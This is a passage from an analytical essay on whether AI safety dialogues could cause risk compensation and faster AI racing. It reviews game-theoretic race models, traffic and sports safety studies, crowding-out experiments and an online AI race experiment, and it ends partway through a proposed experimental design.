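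A lower hazard raises the ceiling and lengthens the race. In one example, the hazard grows exponentially as the technology advances, and firms that go all the way to the ceiling stop after about 3.5 units of time. The formulas imply a 78 per cent chance of disaster by then. Halving the hazard at every level would cut that to 53 per cent if the firms stopped at the same point. But the ceiling moves to 5.2 units, and if the firms follow it, the chance of disaster rises to 83 per cent, so the longer race offsets about 120 per cent of the reduction. If the firms wrongly believe the hazard has halved and race to this later ceiling, the chance is 97 per cent. These percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example and are not forecasts, but they show that the reassuring result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* depends on a safety threshold that catches up.

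If slow monitoring delays news of a stop for too long, endless racing can become an equilibrium even though both firms would prefer to stop together. If the news arrives quickly, firms overshoot the ceiling only briefly.

Trust also matters. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. In their numerical example, if news takes half a unit of time to arrive on average, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each sees at least about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. This threshold is low because the hazard is severe. If the firms think the hazard is 40 per cent lower, the same formula raises the threshold to about 19 per cent. Talks that raise each firm's estimate of that chance from 5 to 15 per cent would therefore make stopping possible if the firms' view of the technology didn't change, but not if the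 talks also convinced them that the hazard is 40 per cent lower.

A modest improvement in monitoring could also do more harm than a large one or none. Suppose each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a rival's actions takes three units of time to arrive, both firms can stop at an agreed moment. If it takes one unit, each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. If it takes half a unit, the news arrives quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

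All this assumes that stopping removes the danger. If the technology already built remains dangerous, fear can have the opposite effect. A firm weighs the gain from going further against the extra danger, and a firm that already expects to lose everything has little left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. When the danger persists, a uniform rise in the hazard prolongs the race, and reassuring people about a danger they can no longer remove might slow it.

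### The prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, compares fear of disaster with the reward for being first. In its model, three AI labs cross a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, with 5 per cent going to safety research and the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

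A lab will accept another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures the danger removed as a fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. Under a rule that bound every lab and maximised their joint payoff, a month of delay would require a fall of 0.25 per cent, just enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A lab that decides alone ignores the loss its speed could cause the other two, which raises its requirement to 0.75 per cent. Competition for the prize raises it further, to 8.3 per cent.

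As a result, racing labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Without any reward for finishing early, they would put in 0.33 per cent, take 55 months and run a 12 per cent risk. Under the joint rule, they would take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk.

The 75 per cent and the 18 months are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose a 50 per cent research share. How much of the gap in risk between racing and the joint rule is due to the contest also depends on when the contest is removed. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it after the labs have started to count the harm to one another closes only 39 per cent. Either way, the contest is a large part of why fear doesn't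 hold these labs back.

The model gives a direct estimate of risk compensation when safety research becomes more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share the labs then choose | Risk at the new speed | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | n/a |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

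The labs offset between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. In the last row, the offset is limited because they have no computing power left to add.

Labs also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter less productive, because each month of delay then adds less safety. Their speed therefore depends on how much delay would help as well as on how large the danger is. A dialogue that left lab leaders in despair about safety research could also speed up the race.

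Gan also raises the share of computing power that every lab must spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves nothing for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Judging by the figures for more productive safety research, it would have fallen to roughly 46 per cent if the labs had not sped up, so the extra speed again cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Under the joint rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent.

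On this basis Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which provides for safety controls and audits, will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its research share and still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk if they led to more or better safety research, although faster development would offset some of the benefit. The model doesn't cover how well the audits work, or whether signing the Accord makes anyone feel safer than they should.

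A voluntary pledge on speed would also do little. If one lab slowed to the pace of the joint rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

### How much false comfort could add

Gan runs the model with a 25 per cent risk at full speed as well as with 75 per cent. Gan chooses the strength of the contest separately for each case so that the labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into research. Because this calibration makes the labs race equally fast in both cases, the comparison can't show how they behave when they become less worried.

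The paper's numbers allow a rough estimate if the contest stays the same. Suppose the true risk at the labs' current speed is 75 per cent, but talks convince them that it is 25 per cent. A month of delay would then seem to remove only about 1.7 per cent of cumulative hazard, far below the 8.3 per cent they require. They would raise their research share to the maximum of 95 per cent, and the true risk would rise to about 81 per cent. If they instead wrongly believed that safety research had become 25 per cent more productive, they would move to a research share of 61 per cent, and the true risk would rise to about 77 per cent.

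These increases are small because the labs are already moving fast. But if whoever set the joint rule made the same mistake about the hazard, the rule would allow a research share of 0.72 per cent instead of 0.06 per cent, and the true risk would rise from 6 per cent to more than 12 per cent. False reassurance may therefore do more harm under a future agreement on pacing than in today's race.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. The labs in the model can't change their research share during the race or react to a rival's lead. The calibration also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and disregard for other labs would then raise the labs' research share above 50 per cent even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although these are not for a full-speed takeoff.

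### Learning how far ahead a rival is

Talks also give competitors information about each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this information can ease competition when one side is far ahead, but intensify it when the race is close. In their model, two states each choose how much to spend on safety, and spending more lowers a state's performance in the race. The winner deploys the technology, and the more it spent on safety, the less likely a disaster is.

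If the better performer always wins and each state can see the other's capability, the leader can be safer the further ahead it is. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 units ahead can maintain half of full safety, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If it is only 0.09 units ahead, it can maintain a tenth of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

When states can't see each other's capabilities, a weak state may cut corners without knowing it has little chance of winning. But in the simulations, openness becomes riskier than secrecy once a lead worth a tenth of the cost of full safety gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to become more decisive as it becomes clearer how to build a technology. If so, sharing information about capabilities would be safest early on.

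Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles to discourage the United States from competing. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible information might have prevented that build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 instead spurred competition by showing the United States that a close rival had moved ahead. President Eisenhower responded by making a delayed satellite project a priority. These cases are consistent with the model, but they differed in other ways, and satellites posed no comparable danger to everyone.

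### Which assumptions separate the models

The models mostly agree that a lower perceived danger weakens restraint, and that a larger reward for winning makes it harder to sustain. They disagree about how much difference a change in perceived danger would make:

| Model | Effect of lower perceived danger | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | None until a cutoff, then pacing can collapse | A pause gives safety time to catch up |
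| *Racing to Ruin* | A longer race | Stopping ends the danger |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Faster research, up to a limit | The prize still rewards speed |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less spending on safety | The winner's own safety level determines the risk |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fits none of these rows. In its model of a race to AGI, the shared risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not deter the players, so playing it down would not speed them up.

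The disagreement is partly about whether a competitor thinks its own restraint would make a disaster less likely. A company leader who expects a rival to build the same dangerous system a few months later has little reason to slow down, however frightening the system is. But a leader who thinks rivals would match a pause, or that a pause would give safety research time to catch up, has a reason to wait, and false reassurance could remove that reason.

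## Risk compensation measured in traffic, sport and medicine

Depending on its assumptions, a model of risk compensation can predict that riskier behavior will cancel none of a safety gain, a quarter of it or more than all of it. Only measurement can narrow that range, and researchers have spent fifty years recording what happens after people get safer cars and equipment.

### Car safety rules

In 1966 the United States began to require seat belts and other safety devices in all new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the devices. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the rules, and found no reduction in deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers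 had responded to the safer cars by driving more aggressively, which cancelled out nearly all of the expected reduction in deaths.

The evidence for this was fragile. The shift from occupants to pedestrians appeared in figures over time but not in comparisons between places. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected the assumptions, the model and the data. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

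In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview given decades later, Peltzman called the 1975 study "primitive" and said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. But Peltzman still thinks that people respond to safety rules and that the critics dispute only the size of the response. Garbacz concluded that it was close to zero.

### Seat belt laws

American states passed seat belt laws at different times, which allows a better test. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths should rise among pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant rise. The laws cut deaths of vehicle occupants by about 4 to 6 per cent, although belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had estimated.

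*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Occupant deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The reduction grew over the first few years, whereas it should have shrunk if drivers had become bolder as they got used to belts. Deaths among people outside the vehicle showed no clear rise in the main results, but three of four analyses that gave larger states more weight showed a rise after states moved from a weaker law to a stronger one. Some compensation is therefore possible, though not enough to cancel the benefit to occupants.

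Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most road safety research is bound to miss compensation. Studies based on crash tests and police reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole populations find about 10 per cent. A study of crashes alone can't count the extra crashes that bolder driving causes. It can also attribute to belts a benefit that comes from the caution of the people who choose to wear them.

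The gap between 45 and 10 per cent arises partly because the lower figures come mainly from studies of laws, and a law changes the habits of only some drivers. Suppose a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 per cent, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent. Deaths would then fall by about 12 per cent even if nobody drove differently. A measured fall of 5 to 9 per cent is consistent with some compensation, but not with the offset of almost 80 per cent needed to explain the whole gap.

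An earlier paper involving the same two researchers, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time about 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and about as many switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, although engineers had expected early airbags to cut the probability of an injury by a fifth. The paper suggests that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips, but it had no data on speed. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

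### Motor racing

Racing drivers are a closer match for competing AI developers than ordinary motorists are, because going slightly faster can win them the race. They are also easier to study. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) reports that the economist Russell Sobel chose NASCAR, the American stock car series, because he could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather.

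Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of risk compensation. A car that was 10 per cent safer led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving, according to a summary in *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, compensation offsets about a fifth of the safety gain, and injuries still fall. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so more reckless newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

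Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule requiring racing drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. According to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. Pope and Tollison also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, who had no new protection from the additional accidents. A safety measure that mainly protects an AI company from lawsuits or embarrassment could similarly increase the risk to everyone else.

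The largest offset in motor racing comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that drivers fully offset the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers because they are further from the point where extra speed stops helping them. By that reasoning, AI developers should also compensate strongly, provided that fear is holding them back at all. But even among the NASCAR drivers, riskier driving offset only about a fifth of the safety gain.

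No measure in these studies clearly increased deaths among the people it was meant to protect. The worst results were in Peltzman's study and in Formula One, where the measures made no difference to total deaths.

### Helmets, masks and HIV drugs

The findings on bicycle helmets are mixed but mostly reassuring. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites a meta-analysis that found that helmets reduce injuries and that there is limited evidence of any negative effect. Among the individual studies it describes, one found that helmets made no difference to speed, another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't, and a third found that cyclists who said they always wore one got into risky situations more often.

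In a survey of 1,779 adult skiers and snowboarders, *Testing the risk compensation hypothesis for safety helmets*, helmet wearers reported going more slowly and challenging themselves less than people without helmets, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. The survey suggests that buying a helmet may be part of a general effort to reduce risk. The same could be true of AI companies that join a safety dialogue. If they are more careful than companies that stay out, the dialogue may not be the cause, and any risk compensation among them would be hard to detect.

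Face masks raised the same worry during the COVID-19 pandemic. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people kept a shorter distance when the other person wore a mask, but that the compensation was at best partial.

One concern about PrEP, the drugs that prevent HIV infection, is that users will stop using condoms. Condoms also protect against infections that PrEP doesn't prevent, so those infections could become more common even if HIV became rarer. Similarly, a dialogue that reduced one danger from AI, such as help with making biological weapons, could make people less careful about dangers it didn't cover.

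### The dispute over how common it is

Critics have good reason to attack the strongest version of the theory, risk homeostasis. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) compares it to a control loop, in which the accident rate per hour on the road ultimately depends on how much risk people will accept for the benefits of driving. Better cars and roads would then make no lasting difference to that rate. The lasting fall in occupant deaths after seat belt laws is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, adds that models in this field have produced hardly any testable predictions, and that before-and-after studies of belt laws can't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

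*Give PrEP a chance* goes further and argues for abandoning the concept of risk compensation altogether. It also says later research proved Peltzman's results wrong. Later research did undermine the claim of a complete offset, but the NASCAR results don't depend on Peltzman's data. The face mask study also distinguishes compensation from homeostasis, the theory that people compensate to keep their perceived risk at a preferred level. Compensation can therefore exist even if that theory is false.

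Defenders also point to studies that observe the same person with and without protection. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, an article in a workplace safety magazine, describes an experiment on Dutch roads in which researchers asked drivers who habitually refused to wear seat belts to buckle up. With the belt on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. This design avoids the bias that arises when careful people choose safer equipment, although people who refuse to wear belts may not be typical drivers. The article, which draws on its writer's own go-kart experiment, calls risk compensation real but says it doesn't cancel the benefits of protection.

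Econlib's essay likewise points out that the offset need not be complete. Most of the disagreement goes away once both sides accept this. The evidence reasonably supports partial offsets, at least where speed brings a clear reward, but it gives little support to the idea that working safety measures usually backfire. If an AI dialogue produced a real safety improvement, the best guess from this record is that faster development would offset some but not all of it.

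### When people compensate

In a 2000 lecture, Hedlund reviewed this literature for specialists in injury prevention and concluded that compensation is unlikely unless four conditions are met. People must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have something to gain from riskier behaviour, and be free to change what they do. Better brakes meet the first condition more easily than airbags, because drivers feel the brakes work at every stop but don't see the airbag until they crash.

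A head of government will notice a safety dialogue with a rival state, and may have opened it in person. An AI company's policy staff will notice it too, but the engineers who train the next model may only read about it in the news. A shared evaluation is harder to miss, because company staff have to provide the model and discuss the results.

Whether the dialogue affects them is much less certain. Unlike better brakes, a joint statement doesn't change the technology, so it can work only by changing people's minds. A head of government relies on briefings and might find a friendly summit reassuring. A company has its own test results, and it would be strange for its leaders to think their model safer because two governments had met. They might worry less about regulation, but that would be a different mechanism.

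The company and the head of government both have something to gain from speed. The company's reward is more direct, since an earlier launch can bring in customers and investment. A head of government may hope for economic growth and a lead over the rival, but would also get much of the blame for a disaster.

The company also has more freedom to respond, unless it is already going as fast as it can. It can bring a launch forward or shorten a test, whereas a head of government can drop a bill, delay an inspection regime or stop pressing for limits.

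Neither the company nor the head of government clearly meets all four conditions. The company has a strong motive and plenty of freedom, but little reason to feel reassured by talks. The head of government is easier to reassure but affects speed only indirectly. If compensation follows a dialogue, it is therefore most likely to start with a government that decides it no longer needs to restrain its companies.

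### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Road users get constant feedback about danger. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* reports that 36,650 people died in American traffic accidents in 2018. Deaths are frequent enough that a government can soon see whether driving has become more dangerous. Individual drivers also learn from near misses.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Car insurance claims fell by 40 per cent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*. Deaths were back at their old level after two years. The most likely explanation is that drivers expected the new arrangement to be dangerous, took great care, and relaxed when they found they could cope. People could not correct a mistaken belief about AI catastrophe from experience in this way, because a month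 without a catastrophe looks much the same whether the annual risk is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. False reassurance could therefore last for years.

Even in a dangerous sport, people can forget what an accident is like. According to the same essay, the last deaths in NASCAR's top three series were in 2001, and by 2015 only eight full-time drivers in its leading series had raced in that era. The essay also expresses concern about drivers who deliberately crash into rivals. A long period without serious accidents can reassure people even without any safety dialogue, so if AI developers become less careful, it is harder to attribute the change to the talks.

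The lack of feedback could also weaken compensation. Drivers speed up partly because they can feel the car grip the road better, but nobody can feel the probability of an AI catastrophe fall, so a company may hardly respond when it does.

The other difference is that seat belts and neck restraints work, while a joint statement may do nothing. In the NASCAR example, a car that is 10 per cent safer and has 2 per cent more accidents still produces about 8 per cent fewer injuries. If the drivers wrongly believed the car was safer, the same rise in accidents would produce 2 per cent more injuries.

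Some evidence suggests that people respond to protection even when it does nothing for them. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) asked people to do laboratory tasks while wearing a device that tracked their eye movements, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks, although the tasks held no danger that a helmet could reduce and the researchers had presented it only as part of the eye tracker. But this was a short-lived effect on low-stakes tasks, and the participants had no reason to think about whether the helmet was protecting them. By contrast, a government deciding whether to regulate AI has months to ask what a joint statement has changed, and has advisers who can answer that question.

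## Experiments on reassurance and on racing

If a government relaxes after a safety dialogue, one likely reason is that voters and officials feel somebody is already dealing with the danger. Researchers can test for this crowding out by telling one randomly chosen group about a partial remedy, telling another group nothing, and comparing how much further action each group supports. Most of these experiments are about climate change and pollution. Another kind of experiment puts people in a race and varies the danger they face.

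### Voluntary programmes and small remedies

The closest parallel to a safety pledge by AI companies comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about voluntary programmes where companies restrain their own behaviour. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

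This supports the part of the third claim about resisting limits, for both officials and the public. It doesn't show that anyone was mistaken, because wanting a weaker law may be reasonable if a voluntary programme already removes some of the pollution. The reassurance is false only if support for regulation falls by more than the programme justifies. Malhotra and colleagues also argue that firms can deliberately adopt modest programmes to head off stricter laws. Such a programme would be cover for the firm, even if the officials it persuades are sincere.

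A set of six experiments, mostly on carbon taxes, helps explain why people respond like this. In the first, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a $40 tax on each ton of carbon emissions. When the tax was the only option, 70 per cent supported it. Another group could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy plans by default but let them opt out. In this group, 55 per cent supported the tax, although they could have chosen both policies.

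In a later experiment, the green default reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent, but a similar default for pension saving made no difference, so the drop wasn't just due to reluctance to approve two policies at once. The effect also appeared in a survey of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs involving public policy. Support for the tax was 76 per cent among those who considered it first and 59 per cent among those who considered the green default first.

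The last experiment tested whether people overrate the small remedy, the default. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when people decided on it first and 60 per cent when they decided on the default first, a gap that could be due to chance. When the researchers explained that the default would do little to cut total emissions, support for the tax was 72 per cent and support for the default stayed about the same. This looks like false reassurance that accurate information can correct.

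But another message worked just as well. When people read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, 73 per cent supported the tax. The default apparently appealed to people partly because it offered a way to avoid a painful tax. Even people who knew the tax would achieve more were less likely to support it once the default was available.

A safety dialogue may therefore crowd out support for limits on AI most among people who expect to lose from them. A legislator who worries about growth, or about losing to a rival country, has a reason to welcome talks as a substitute for a bill. A voter who expects to lose nothing from slower development has less reason to exaggerate what the talks have achieved. However, the participants' decisions were hypothetical, and the effect was smaller and statistically uncertain when the researchers repeated the first experiment with 800 people.

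### Solar geoengineering

Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, has mostly reached a different conclusion. Geoengineering is a partial remedy because it leaves greenhouse gases in the air, and critics have long feared that the prospect of it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) gave 2,284 Americans short texts on several subjects. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third read nothing about the climate. Participants could then give up to 30 pence of their earnings to a charity and click on a petition. They also said whether they supported a carbon tax and whether they planned to cut their own emissions. Questions on other topics made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

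Reading about geoengineering had no detectable effect on donations or on support for a carbon tax. Between 14 and 16 per cent of each group gave to a climate charity. Average support for a carbon tax, on a five-point scale, was 3.71 in the group that read about geoengineering and 3.80 in the group that read nothing about the climate. The data rule out a fall in tax support of more than about 0.2 points and a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share who donated, but smaller effects are possible. The sample was 57 per cent liberal, and one short text may do little to change settled views on climate policy.

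Earlier results were mixed, according to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo. In an experiment by Raimi and colleagues, reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and the size of the reduction depended on how geoengineering was described. Other experiments found no effect or greater support for action. A test on Facebook with about 340,000 people found little effect in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings.

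Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also describe a disaster game in which players acting as citizens did not relax, though players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. If real officials make the same mistake, they might needlessly keep good news about AI safety from the public.

People answer surveys like these alone, but *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) put 120 students in groups of three that faced a shared loss. In each period, every player had 100 units of money and could invest some in mitigation, which reduced the loss for the whole group. After five periods, players in half of the sessions could also use geoengineering, which was free but gave only partial protection. They decided whether to use it after seeing the group's mitigation.

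Investment was about 48 units in both sets of sessions for the first five periods. It then fell to 33 in the groups without geoengineering but only to 41 in the groups with it. So players invested more in addressing the underlying problem when a partial remedy was available, which is the opposite of crowding out.

The likely reason for this result makes it less encouraging for AI dialogue. The highest level of geoengineering that any player chose applied to the whole group, and too much of it was costly. Players chose about 25 per cent more geoengineering than was best for the group. Cherry and colleagues suggest that people invested in mitigation partly to reduce the need for geoengineering and so limit the harm another player could do by overusing it. A joint statement on AI safety poses no such threat, so it gives nobody a similar reason to work harder.

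A green energy default weakens support for stronger action, but a description of geoengineering usually doesn't. A plausible explanation is that the default sounds harmless and costs almost nothing, whereas the description of geoengineering reminds people how bad things could get. A safety dialogue could be more like the default if people see a headline about a friendly summit, or more like geoengineering if they read a public account of the dangers that the experts discussed.

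The methods also differ. Participants in the carbon tax experiments answered questions about both policies within a few minutes, which encourages people to treat one as a replacement for the other. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo scattered their questions among unrelated topics. In politics, crowding out may therefore be most likely when a legislature is considering an AI bill while a dialogue is in the news.

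### A race with known risks

None of these experiments included a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them. Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, the player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did.

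Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

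Before collecting any data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60. In the main analysis, which covered 338 participants, players in both of these groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

According to the researchers' formulas, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each with a maximum of 60 per cent, and 7 each with a maximum of 90 per cent. Risk tolerance, as measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

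The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one version of the analysis, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their main prediction had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm it. They had also planned an analysis of risk preferences that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the rival's move had a much smaller effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

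The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

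The group with a maximum of 10 per cent behaved more as the four-step argument predicts, choosing Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison of averages, these players were significantly more reckless than the other two groups. But that comparison treats the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. When the researchers allowed for this and for differences in age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks, the gap was no longer significant.

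They also added this group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

### What the race experiment says about the third claim

Players took the maximum risk as often when it was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, which counts against the part of the third claim about speeding up. If AI developers are like these players, a dialogue that calmed their fear of the technology would hardly affect their pace, but one that led each of them to expect restraint from the other might slow them both down.

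The 60 and 90 per cent risks may also lie on the same side of a cutoff, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a change in perceived danger matters only if it crosses one. If players could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the researchers' formulas would imply cutoffs at about 51 and 92 per cent. Between those cutoffs, it is stable for both players to choose Safe or for both to choose Unsafe. Below 51 per cent, only both choosing Unsafe is stable. If so, it makes sense that the two higher-risk groups behaved alike and that the 10 per cent group took more risks.

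The problem with this reading is that real players can copy each other's moves. When the researchers include such strategies, their model predicts much safer play at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants did not play that way. The model fits the data best when players' choices depend only weakly on what each strategy earns. Many participants may not have worked out how much the risk reduced their expected earnings.

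Even if the result from the 10 per cent group is real, players lost very little of their extra safety by choosing Unsafe more often. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33 per cent chance of a setback. Cutting the maximum to 10 per cent would have reduced that chance to 5.6 per cent if behaviour had stayed the same, and at the higher rate of Unsafe play it was 6.4 per cent. The change in behaviour therefore offset about 3 per cent of the reduction in risk, compared with about a fifth among NASCAR drivers. But if the maximum had stayed at 60 per cent and players had only believed it was 10 per cent, the same change in behaviour would have raised their chance of a setback from 33 to 38 per cent.

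Players in the experiment knew the true maximum and saw their own current risk on screen in every round, so the experiment could not produce false reassurance. It tested how people respond to a danger they understand, which is only part of what the third claim requires.

A reckless player also endangered only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the rival too. If the danger were shared, a rival's Unsafe move would give a player reason both to hurry and to worry, and it isn't obvious which would affect their behavior more. Finally, the stakes were small. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. People who accept a likely loss of £2 might be more careful when a company or a country is at stake.

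The tendency to copy a rival could make false reassurance more harmful. If talks persuaded only one of two competitors that the technology was safer, that competitor might speed up, and the other might follow without changing its own view of the danger.

### A race in which rivals talk first

In a more direct test of the argument, both players would face the same disaster, and some pairs would exchange safety statements before they race. A simple game with invented payoffs shows what such an experiment could measure.

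Two players each choose Safe or Unsafe. If they make the same choice, they earn £5 each. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player earns £6 and the other £4. If at least one chooses Unsafe, there is a 25 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A player's best choice depends on how likely they think the disaster is and how much they trust the rival. In the table, trust means the estimated chance that the rival will choose Safe.

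| Believed chance of disaster | Expected earnings if rival is Safe | Expected earnings if rival is Unsafe | Trust needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Safe £5.00, Unsafe £4.50 | Safe £3.00, Unsafe £3.75 | Over 60% |
| 20% | Safe £5.00, Unsafe £4.80 | Safe £3.20, Unsafe £4.00 | Over 80% |
| 10% | Safe £5.00, Unsafe £5.40 | Safe £3.60, Unsafe £4.50 | No amount is enough |

Suppose talks raise each player's trust from 50 to 70 per cent. If both still put the chance of disaster at 25 per cent, they should now choose Safe, and the talks have prevented a race. If the talks also persuade them that the chance is only 20 per cent, trust of 70 per cent is no longer enough and they should choose Unsafe. Researchers can therefore use the same game to test for both the benefit that supporters of dialogue expect and the harm that critics fear.

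Players could not know the exact chance of disaster, because then no statement could mislead them about it. Each might instead see a few balls drawn from a bag in which a quarter of the balls are red, and know that a red ball will mean disaster. The researchers would then divide the pairs at random into four groups:

- pairs with no contact before the race
- pairs that chat about something unrelated
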